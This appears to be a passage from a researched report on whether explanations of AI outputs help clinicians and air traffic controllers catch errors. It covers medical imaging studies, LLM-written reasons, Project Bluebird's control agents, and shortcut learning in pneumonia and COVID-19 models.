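*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians, who, unlike online workers pricing apartments, have plenty of expertise to compare with an explanation. The study randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

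The participants were 73.0 per cent accurate on two cases without a model. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, and half the participants also saw heat maps. The researchers had deliberately biased the models for three of the six cases. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs.

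| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from biased advice, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have done slight harm or prevented more than half of the loss. Clinicians still lost a lot of accuracy by using the biased model's predictions, even when they could see that it was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray.

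To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice that the bones are highlighted, realise that a model has no good reason to diagnose pneumonia from bones, and give the prediction less weight. Medical training helps with the second step but not much with the third. Clinicians are used to colleagues who reach sound conclusions for poor reasons, and an 85-year-old patient may still have pneumonia even if the model predicted it for a bad reason.

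When the advice is good, clinicians often appreciate explanations without getting more cases right. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues reported a study in which 116 dermatologists tried to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Their system named the features that dermatologists look for and marked where it had found them. These explanations increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but did not make their diagnoses more accurate than the system's plain predictions did. This is a stronger test of explanations than one using vague heat maps, because the system used the experts' own vocabulary.

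*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons. They read 25 brain scans and were right in 82.5 per cent of cases on their own, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when a saliency map was added. The last increase was not significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the scans again.

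The review rated only eight studies, about 16 per cent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, and not all of these measured decisions. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust, and another found that 118 non-experts preferred counterfactuals to two kinds of feature attribution. Neither result shows whether explanations would help doctors make fewer mistakes.

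Treatment advice is harder to score than a diagnosis because the right answer may be unknown. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues studied 24 intensive care clinicians using a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the tool. But the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. A controller might accept the heading tool's right turn but make it 20 degrees instead of 15. Counting this as either agreement or disagreement when calculating an agreement rate would be misleading.

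In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and giving them explanations made no significant difference.

### Reasons written by language models

Most of these experiments used highlights, charts or formulas. Language models can now give reasons in ordinary prose, and these have a larger effect on people's decisions.

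Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to classify 12 pictures each as melanoma or a harmless mole. An image model gave advice that was right for ten pictures and wrong for two. One group saw only the model's prediction and confidence. The others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar pictures with the same label, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with deciding without the advice.

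| Display | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons helped most when the advice was right and did most harm when it was wrong. Overall, they led to more correct answers than the plain prediction because the advice was right for ten of the twelve pictures. They added about 0.48 correct answers over those ten pictures and reduced the total by about 0.13 over the other two. If an error caused by wrong advice does more than 3.7 times as much harm as a missed correction, the written reasons do more harm than good. If people behaved the same way with a poorer model, the reasons would reduce accuracy once its advice was right less than about 58 per cent of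 the time.

The reasons were persuasive because GPT-4V wrote them to support the image model's answer, whatever that was. In one case the image model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text cited the mole's asymmetry, a recognised sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely contained invented signs, but it often included ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A member of the public has no way of knowing how much asymmetry is too much. Such reasons also do not show what the image model computed, since a different model wrote them afterwards.

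When the advice was wrong, written reasons also weakened the connection between people's confidence and their accuracy. This matters for patients at home, because someone who feels unsure about a mole can still go to a doctor.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each picture. Without advice, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5 per cent of cases, and advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The plain prediction helped them most. The researchers describe experienced doctors as resilient to wrong advice, even with written reasons, but these doctors had so few correct answers to give up that wrong advice could hardly have lowered their score much. The experiment doesn't show whether they would resist wrong advice on diseases they usually recognise.

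The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, 20 real cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The other groups received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was already an old model when the study appeared.

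Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked list gave no significant improvement over working alone.

The groups did not get the same advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 without it. Each case is worth 5 points of a radiologist's score, so this one-case difference could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The step-by-step group still came out ahead when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which the diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format.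 They point out that this also removed the cases in which the advice made the most difference. A better analysis is hard with only 20 cases, but a cleaner experiment would hold the diagnosis fixed and vary only the explanation.

The step-by-step reasoning did not make the radiologists more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 30.4 per cent of answers matched the wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6 per cent with little or no explanation, and 80.0 per cent with a ranked list that had the wrong diagnosis at the top. These percentages come from only a handful of cases, which differed between groups, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake without GPT-4. Still, the ranked list in this experiment seems to have encouraged radiologists to fix on one diagnosis too early, which lists of alternatives are commonly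 used to prevent.

Heat maps mostly made little difference to decisions in the earlier studies, but the new studies show that written reasons can affect decisions considerably, so errors in those reasons matter more.

### Why do the results differ?

One likely reason the results differ is that only some explanations help a person check the answer. A map over a face shows where the model found evidence, but nobody can work out an age from it. The apartment formula let people recalculate the predicted price but not judge whether it was sensible. By contrast, step-by-step reasoning may include a particular finding on a scan, which a radiologist can look for.

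Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with 731 people who had to find their way out of a maze with a simulated AI adviser. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit and accept the advice when checking isn't worth the effort. This also explains why people ignored the maps of faces, since studying a map took extra work and didn't improve their answers.

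The heading tool could explain a proposed turn with either a bar chart or a drawing. A controller couldn't use a bar chart showing that closing speed mattered more than height gap to check the proposal quickly. A drawing of the two predicted paths, with the smallest distance between them marked, would let the controller see at a glance whether a 15-degree turn keeps the aircraft far enough apart. The drawing would not reveal every error, because wrong wind data would make both it and the proposal wrong.

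Expertise should help, but only if it covers what the explanation shows. The clinicians in Jabbour's study knew where pneumonia appears on an X-ray, but few would have had practice judging a model that estimates age from bones. Comparing the public with the doctors in the dermatology study is not a fair test of expertise because the two groups had different tasks, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

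Whether explanations seem to help also depends on the model's accuracy, because an explanation that mainly makes people agree more will seem to help whenever the model is usually right. The models in these experiments made more errors than a working tool should. The dermatology model was wrong on one picture in six, and half of the predictions in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues came from biased models. A controller who sees one bad proposal in 100 may be less watchful than someone who sees one every few minutes, so the laboratory results could well underestimate over-reliance.

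Time pressure is the least explored of these influences. People took about 17 seconds per beer review and about a minute per logic question, but none of these experiments compared a short deadline with a long one. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, argues that designers should fit explanations to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. Her framework is a plausible proposal rather than a measured result, and it draws on human factors research and workshops with interface designers.

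### How close are these tasks to safety-critical work?

Most of the participants worked alone with still images or text, and mistakes harmed nobody. Earlier research was even less like safety-critical work, since many of the comparative studies reviewed by Sperrle and colleagues concerned recommendations or social media feeds. Reading a scan with a short case description resembles part of a radiologist's job quite closely, though a radiologist might also look at older scans or call the referring doctor. None of the experiments described here involved air traffic controllers, whose decisions affect the next problem they face.

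Both online workers and clinicians have accepted wrong advice despite a visible warning sign, so it would be rash to assume that controllers are immune. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, because controllers train for years to spot conflicts and can compare a proposal with their own plan.

An assessor who wants better evidence could borrow the set-up of *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. In a simulated intensive care unit, physicians examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis. When a researcher playing the nurse asked, they prescribed the patient's treatment for the next hour. Other doctors had checked beforehand which of the AI recommendations were safe and which were unsafe.

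In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations for recommended insulin doses so that the stated reasons were wrong, and did not warn the clinicians. A simulator study could adapt this method by giving controllers sound and unsound proposals from the heading tool, each with genuine or shuffled reasons. If they accept unsound proposals equally often with both kinds of reason, the explanations are not helping them detect bad advice.

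### Making people think first

A designer can change when people see the advice instead of improving the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to reduce the carbohydrates. In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away. In three other versions, people had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to ask for it. The researchers call these requirements cognitive forcing.

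The three versions reduced over-reliance compared with the ordinary ones, although people still accepted some bad suggestions. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that picks its interface by user satisfaction would therefore probably reject the safer design, and a hospital that asks its staff which version they prefer might do the same.

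Other experiments suggest that deciding first protects people against bad advice more than it raises their average accuracy. In both groups tested by Xu and colleagues, people did worse on cases with wrong advice if they saw the advice before deciding for themselves. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula were then no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who could not. But in the age experiment by Chu and colleagues, the average error was 8.5 years for people who guessed first and 8.4 for those who saw the estimate immediately.

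A ten-second delay before the heading tool shows its proposal is harmless in a quiet hour, but not when a controller has less than a minute to separate two aircraft. Requiring controllers to make a first decision on every conflict would also add work during busy periods. The tool could instead delay its proposal only in unusual situations, if it can detect them, or only during training. If controllers must always work out a heading before seeing the tool's proposal, they get a second opinion but do no less work, and an air navigation company that bought the tool to reduce workload would have to decide whether a second opinion is worth the price.

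## How do domain experts use explanations to validate a tool?

When two aircraft are converging, a controller has less than a minute to consider the heading tool's proposal. A controller who reviews the tool before it enters service can spend an hour on one conflict, studying and questioning the tool's explanation. Reviewers also try to find weaknesses in simulated traffic that controllers would otherwise discover at work. In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), a controller recalls that everyone was nervous when automatic conflict alerts were introduced, but that they soon learned the small minority of situations in which the alerts were wrong.

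### How to review a case

Reviewers need a random sample of recorded conflicts to represent ordinary traffic and a separate set to cover difficult conditions, such as storms, slow climbs and conflicts near the edge of a sector. They should keep the two sets of results separate, because a pooled error rate would describe neither set. Both sets should include cases the tool got wrong. The clinicians' review of heat maps in *PulmoX-Net* did not include such cases.

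Live traffic would be even more representative. Keane and colleagues list shadowing of live data among the planned capabilities of Project Bluebird's simulator. In a shadow trial, a tool generates proposals for real traffic, but the controllers handling that traffic don't see them.

Before seeing the tool's answer, the expert writes down the instruction they would give, the other aircraft that constrain it, and any alternative instructions that would be acceptable. Without a written record, an expert who sees a reasonable proposal can easily believe they would have chosen it themselves. Listing the alternatives keeps reviewers from counting a 20-degree turn as an error merely because the expert chose 15 degrees. Deciding first is hard to justify in live work because it takes time, but reviewers have enough time to do it.

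The expert then gives one verdict on the proposal before seeing the explanation and another after seeing it. If the verdict changes, the reviewers know the explanation changed it. Each case falls into one of four groups.

| | Expert accepts the reason | Expert rejects the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts the proposal | Agreement | Possible luck or shortcut |
| Expert rejects the proposal | Possible bad input, or a sound reason given too much weight | Possible fault in the model or its training data |

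The groups can indicate where to look, but someone still has to find out whether the model, the display or the expert is at fault. Suppose the tool proposes a right turn where the expert would have left the aircraft alone, and the display highlights a second aircraft that the expert considers irrelevant. The developer can remove the second aircraft from the simulation and run the tool again. If the tool still proposes the turn, and no other aircraft requires it, the display highlighted an aircraft that did not affect the proposal.

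If the proposal disappears, the display was right. The developer can then test whether the other aircraft should have mattered by running the traffic forward without the turn, with different winds and slower pilot responses. If the two aircraft come too close in some of these runs, the expert has overlooked a real risk. Simulation cannot settle every question of technique, so a second expert who has not seen the first one's verdict should judge the rest.

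Experts and developers may also struggle to understand each other. For example, a controller might complain that the tool gives too much attention to an aircraft, but the developer needs to know which input or rule causes this. Antweiler and Fuchs note that clinicians and data scientists often use different terms, and they see specialists in visual analysis as intermediaries.

### Which aircraft matter to the agent?

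Project Bluebird has tried parts of such a review with air traffic controllers. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, the team has more than 40 experts from NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project's automated controllers, called agents, could one day propose changes of heading or height to a human controller.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to watch the rule-based agent Hawk and the optimising agent Falcon in a simulated sector. After discussions with controllers, the researchers had decided to display "relevant aircraft", the traffic that materially constrains a safe and efficient plan for one selected aircraft. Controllers already think in these terms, and an agent that identifies the wrong aircraft as relevant is probably solving the wrong problem.

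Hawk marks any aircraft that risks losing separation from the selected one. It works out only the next instruction, so it has no plan to display. Controllers had to judge from its past instructions whether it behaved as though it had a plan.

Falcon first looks for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector and marks the traffic that constrains it. It then adds the aircraft relevant to that traffic and optimises all their paths together. If aircraft A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C, Falcon can mark C as relevant to A even though A and C never come near each other.

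On the screen, a green box surrounds the selected aircraft and coloured circles surround the relevant ones. Magenta lines show Falcon's plan. A scrolling list in the corner shows the latest instructions in order for both agents.

The controllers thought aloud as they watched. In one exercise, Hawk circled an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was catching it up. The controllers thought this much too cautious, since "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At 12 knots, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. If the faster aircraft was 10 miles behind, it would have taken 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile separation minimum, and one of the two might well have left the sector by then. Without the circle, the controllers would have seen Hawk's instructions but had to guess which aircraft had prompted them.

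Fixing the fault takes more thought than finding it. If the developers made Hawk ignore every aircraft catching up at less than 15 knots, it would also ignore one only 5.5 miles behind that would break the separation minimum in two and a half minutes. A rule based on the time left before separation is lost would handle both cases.

The controllers also found a fault they could not explain. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft, AKK8, when they thought it could have resumed its own route. They recognised this from experience as bad technique, which they called over-controlling, but the display did not show why Hawk did it. A developer would have to trace which of Hawk's rules was responsible.

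The controllers saw a benefit in Falcon's complete plans but found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's. One said that Hawk immediately shows what is relevant, whereas Falcon also shows its plans for all the other flights, which is "a lot to interpret". A reviewer who can pause the simulation may want this detail because it shows problems before they occur, but it could be distracting on a busy radar screen.

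Understanding the agents did not lead the controllers to trust them. The controllers often judged the agents' work to be below the standard of good controlling, and one described becoming increasingly negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn trust if its controlling falls short of professional standards. This result is useful for validation, though it would count as a failure in a study that measured success by how much trust increased.

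Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. The short paper does not report how many controllers took part, and the study had no comparison group that watched the agents without the displays. The paper also does not mention the controllers recording their own solutions first. Their diagnosis of the 12-knot catch-up is convincing, but the paper does not report testing a corrected rule.

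### An examination for agents

The tests by Carvell and colleagues relied on instructors' assessments of what the agents did. The researchers adapted NATS's five-month basic course for new trainees, which follows legal requirements from the British aviation regulator. Over 15 workshops, controllers and instructors worked out which of the course's 39 practical objectives an agent could reasonably attempt. They kept the safety, controlling, planning and coordination categories. They left out communication, because the agents send instructions through software instead of speaking, and human factors, which covers, for example, a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

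Agents can practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway before they attempt the hidden examination exercises. For each examination run, an instructor grades every competency on a four-point scale and explains the grades in a report. The certified assessor bases the final verdict on these reports. The scheme has no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may.

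The reports show that an expert can contribute more than a score. In Hawk's first examination, three aircraft failed to reach the heights agreed with the next sector, and one missed by so much that it affected two sectors above. The assessor noted that Hawk had not tried circling this aircraft to give it time to lose height. The comments on planning described short-term fixes with little sign of an overall plan.

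The developers then used the expert's explanation to change Hawk's logic so that it would detect conflicts earlier, position aircraft in advance and give more priority to the agreed heights. In the second examination, every aircraft reached its agreed height, and the assessor noted that Hawk was moving aircraft early to make room for climbs and descents.

People who accept a grade can still disagree about what caused the failure. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says that the first trials confirmed a solid underlying design and that the real issue was processing power. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the instructor in real time. He does not name the agent, and his explanation fits poorly with Hawk's improvement after changes to its logic, though it may well be right for another agent. Researchers could check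 by rerunning the same exercises without the time limit and having instructors mark recordings of both versions without knowing which is which. Even if Cannon is right, an agent that needs more computing time than the traffic allows is unfit for live use.

A satisfactory grade in all four competencies would also have limited meaning, because the basic course is only the first stage of a controller's training. Carvell and colleagues do not claim to test full operational air traffic control.

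### Replaying a decision

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, another Bluebird agent. Mallard follows hand-written rules and works in an airspace where aircraft fly along predefined GPS-guided lanes. Every few seconds it simulates the next hour of traffic, including wind changes, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact.

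Mallard classifies each conflict it predicts by whether each aircraft is climbing, descending or level, how their directions relate, and which is faster. Four vertical combinations, three kinds of direction and three kinds of speed difference make 36 types. Each type has a ranked list of manoeuvres. For two aircraft meeting head-on, Mallard might first try moving them to parallel lanes, then changing the height of one. After each attempt it simulates the whole sector again, because the manoeuvre may create a conflict with a third aircraft. It accepts the first complete plan that keeps all the aircraft apart, even if a better one exists.

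A replay display links each conflict to its type, the manoeuvre Mallard chose and the resulting changes to the plan. In one example, an aircraft is due to descend through another's height in about 13 minutes while too close to it horizontally. The reviewer can drag a slider to that moment and see whether the conflict is real. If it is, they can check whether Mallard classified it correctly and chose a suitable manoeuvre. Any disagreement is then about a specific step, which the developer can find in the rules.

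The replay records what the program did, while a saliency map estimates it afterwards, so the replay raises fewer doubts about fidelity. But it depends heavily on the simulator. If the simulator makes an aircraft climb too fast, the plan and its replay contain the same mistake, and the reviewer sees a convincing solution that would not work. Reviewers may also want to know why Mallard rejected the manoeuvres higher on its list, since a controller who would have used one of them needs the reason to judge whether the rejection was right.

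Kent and colleagues intend the replay for training and validation. During live work, controllers would instead see a simpler display of planned paths, instructions ready to issue and conflict alerts, and could look up the reasoning. Prototypes of both displays exist, but nobody has yet evaluated them with controllers.

British controllers and instructors reviewed Mallard's logic in structured walkthroughs and found that it broadly matched familiar reasoning. The sessions also led to changes in how Mallard ranks manoeuvres. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because agreeing with reasoning that someone has just presented is easier than arriving at it independently. The team has also tested Mallard on only a few basic training scenarios with isolated conflicts.

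Hawk, Falcon and Mallard follow procedures that people designed, which makes it easier to decide what to show. Project Bluebird has also trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents this agent as a case study in explainability. A learned agent has no written rules to replay. Mehmeti and colleagues faced this problem with their simulated route around a no-fly zone, but they interpreted the bar charts themselves, and their results include no controller's judgement. Medicine offers better examples of experts examining what a model has learned from data.

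### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model, a neural network, scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, scored 0.77. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of records, produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

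Physicians could explain why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than average. Hospitals usually admitted them, often directly to intensive care, and this treatment lowered their death rate. Sending them home because a model rated them low-risk would have taken away the care that had kept them alive. The team abandoned the neural network and chose logistic regression. They could have corrected the asthma problem in the network, but they worried that it contained similar patterns nobody could see.

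Caruana and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which gives every feature its own readable curve. On records of 14,199 patients, it was as accurate as the best models they compared it with. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but this time anyone who looked at the asthma term could see it.

Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 4 in 100 patients with asthma die after intensive care, 8 in 100 other patients die after ordinary care, and 15 in 100 patients with asthma would die if sent home. The model learns the first two rates, and the test data show the same rates because those patients were treated in the same way as the patients in the training data. The third rate is missing from the records because hospitals did not send patients with asthma home.

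The model fitted the records correctly, the curve showed the model's behaviour accurately, and the physicians were right too. The fault was in the task the developers had set. The model predicted deaths under the usual treatment, but the hospital wanted to know which patients could do without it. Reviewers should therefore also check the task and the data when they look for faults. Antweiler and Fuchs warn that many clinical systems rely on data originally collected for another purpose.

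### Editing the model by hand

Once physicians have found a misleading curve, they may be able to correct it directly. GAM Changer, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2022, displays the curves of a generalised additive model and lets an expert select part of a curve and flatten it, move it up or down, smooth a jump or make it rise steadily. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients and for those affected by the edit. It also shows what else the affected patients have in common, and keeps a history so that others can see each change and undo it.

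For asthma, a physician could set the effect to zero. In this kind of model, each feature adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5, and a patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 8 per cent, which means odds of 0.08 to 0.92, or 0.087. Removing the asthma effect multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65:

$$0.087 \times 1.65 \approx 0.143, \qquad \frac{0.143}{1 + 0.143} \approx 0.125$$

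The predicted risk is now 12.5 per cent. If the hospital admits everyone above 10 per cent, the edit changes the decision for this patient.

Developers then have to test the edited model again. Its accuracy on the old records will probably fall, because the physician removed a pattern that helps predict outcomes in those records, so a fall doesn't show whether the edit was right. Physicians who took no part in the edit should record their own decisions for the patients whose predictions have crossed the admission threshold, then review those cases. The hospital also needs to know how many more patients it would admit and whether it has the beds.

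Other parts of the model may contain the same mistake. If the model has a separate term for the combination of asthma and age, flattening the asthma term does not change it. Related features, such as inhaler use, may also lower the predicted risk because they partly reflect the benefit of intensive care. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could make this worse, because inhaler use would then become the model's best indicator of asthma. The developers should check the curves of related features and test the edited model on invented patients who differ only in whether they have asthma.

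Setting asthma's effect to zero is a guess. Physicians may believe that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they cannot work out from these records by how much. GAM Changer lets experts override a curve learned from thousands of patient records based on what they believe, so the reason for an edit needs as much scrutiny as the original curve.

### Changing the picture

An image classifier has no curve for a physician to read or edit. DeGrave and colleagues (2023) brought in medical expertise another way when they audited five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma from harmless marks that resemble it. They trained a generative model to alter skin images. From one photograph, it could produce two versions, one that a classifier rated as more likely to be melanoma and one rated as less likely, while keeping them as similar as possible in other respects.

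Dermatologists compared the altered images, described what had changed and judged whether it was medically meaningful. Some changes affected the pattern of pigment in the mark, which dermatologists also use. Others affected the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the whole photograph. A classifier that responds to colour balance could change its output when a clinic changes its lighting.

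These counterfactual images gave the dermatologists information that heat maps lack, because a physician who sees a mole become darker can name what changed. The classifier and the generative model determine which changes alter the output, and the physician interprets what those changes mean medically.

The method has its own weaknesses. The generative model may change several things together, for example making a mole darker and the surrounding skin pinker, so that the physician notices one change while the classifier responds to the other. It is also limited to the kinds of change it has learned to make. Developers can test a suspicion about colour balance by adjusting only the colours of real photographs and recording how often the classifier's output changes.

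### Where expert judgement falls short

All these procedures treat expert judgement as a standard, but experts disagree. Suppose two controllers each reject 10 of the heading tool's 100 proposals, but only four proposals are rejected by both. The tool then has four bad proposals if both controllers must reject a proposal for it to count, 10 if one particular controller decides, and 16 if either controller's rejection is enough. All 16 deserve a second look in a safety review, though some rejections may only reflect differences of habit. Carvell and colleagues found that instructors marked agents about as consistently as they marked human trainees, so the disagreement does not seem to come from the novelty of judging a machine.

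Simkute describes a growing gap between newer experts, who know more about AI, and older ones, who know more about the work. A review panel drawn from only one group could miss faults that the other would notice. Kent and colleagues propose recording where controllers would have preferred a different manoeuvre from Mallard's and why, which might show whether their objections concern safety or only style.

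Experts may also reject a valid pattern because it is unfamiliar. Sun damage in the skin around a mole helps dermatologists assess the risk of melanoma, even though that skin may look irrelevant to whether the mole is cancerous. A classifier that uses skin texture might therefore be using a real clue, or it might be picking up differences between cameras. A physician's objection to the use of skin texture is a reason to investigate, and testing the classifier on new photographs from other clinics could help show which explanation is right.

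Falcon raises a similar difficulty because it tends to choose highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable techniques that instructors teach. Carvell and colleagues note that its solutions matched those techniques less well than Hawk's did. A controller quoted by Stuff sees promise in an agent that can consider a flight's whole trajectory, and such an agent might well give unfamiliar instructions. But the instructors have a serious reason for their preference, because a colleague can more easily take over traffic that is arranged in a familiar way. Testers could run Falcon's plans with strong winds, slow pilots and radio failures, and have a controller take over halfway through. If the aircraft stay safely apart and the controller copes, the unfamiliar technique deserves reconsideration.

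Experts are least likely to notice a mistake when a tool gives the right answer for the wrong reason, because nothing prompts them to object. A physician reviewing a young asthma patient with mild pneumonia would probably agree that the risk was low, and could approve hundreds of such cases without discovering what the model had learned about asthma. The controllers watching Hawk faced a similar risk because they could infer a plan only from its past instructions. A series of sensible instructions can look planned even though Hawk works out only the next one.

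Reviewers can guard against this by choosing cases in which the good reason and the suspected bad one lead to different answers. Suppose the heading tool proposes a right turn, and the expert approves because there is traffic on the left. The tool may only have learned that controllers in this sector usually turn aircraft right, because a military area on the left was closed to airliners when the training data were recorded. Both reasons support a right turn here. If the reviewers move the traffic to the right and open the military area, a tool that responds to traffic should propose a left turn, while one that has only learned the local habit will still propose a right turn, towards the traffic.

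## How do developers use explanations to find faults?

When a controller suspects that the heading tool has merely learned a local habit, a developer has to find out whether that is true and what to change. Explanations help the developer decide where to look first, but confirming a fault requires an experiment on the model.

### From a suspicion to a repair

Suppose a military area lies to the left of a busy route and closes to airliners on weekday afternoons. The tool receives the time of day but not the area's status. A developer examining one proposed right turn finds that the time of day has the tallest bar in the feature-attribution chart, although it does not affect which turn would keep two aircraft apart.

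The developer first needs a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "If we change only the time, from 15:00 to 21:00, many right turns will become left turns." "The tool relies too much on the time" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. The developer then collects the other proposals in which the time has a tall bar and looks for what they have in common. If nearly all of them concern aircraft beside the military area, the tool has probably learned the area's timetable. If they come from all over the airspace, the developer needs a different idea.

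For the experiment, the developer takes 1,000 recorded conflicts in which the tool proposed a right turn, changes only the time, and runs the tool again. Suppose 310 proposals switch to the left. This alone doesn't show that the time is responsible, because an unstable model might switch as often after any change. So the developer also makes a change that should not matter, such as moving every aircraft by a few metres. If only 8 proposals switch this time, the change in time accounts for nearly all of the effect. The tool could then send an airliner towards the military area on the first evening the military stays later than usual.

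The chart could not have established this, because the watermark study by Clark and colleagues showed that a highlighted feature is not always a learned shortcut. The developer's experiment changes one input, holds the others constant and records what the tool does, so its result would hold even if the chart were wrong or the developer had guessed which input to change.

Experiments can also mislead, particularly when changing an input doesn't change the output. If the tool also infers the timetable from the amount of traffic, it may keep proposing right turns after the developer changes the clock, because the traffic still indicates the same timetable. The developer would then have to change both the clock and the amount of traffic.

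Giving the tool the area's actual status and adding recordings from days with an unusual timetable would be a better repair than deleting the time from the inputs, which could fail for the same reason. After retraining, the developer repeats the experiment, checks that the tool has not become worse at other conflicts, and tests it on traffic from another sector or from a period after the timetable changed.

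### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the data explained this accuracy. The teams had typically taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering on the film, therefore also separated infected from uninfected patients.

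The researchers audited copies of the models built from published instructions, because most teams publish these rather than their trained models, as DeGrave told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The COVID-positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 from a single American hospital. A second data set drew both groups from collections in the Valencia region of Spain.

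Models trained on the first data set did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Models trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first set. This surprised the researchers, who had expected data from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

A developer can see from a drop in performance at outside hospitals that something is wrong, but not what. The models might have learned real signs of disease that were rarer in Spain, where laboratory tests determined the labels and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. To check, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and using simpler models did not reduce it either.

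The researchers then used saliency maps to look for the shortcuts. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the edges of the picture or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They also trained a generative model to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The model changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed the letters.

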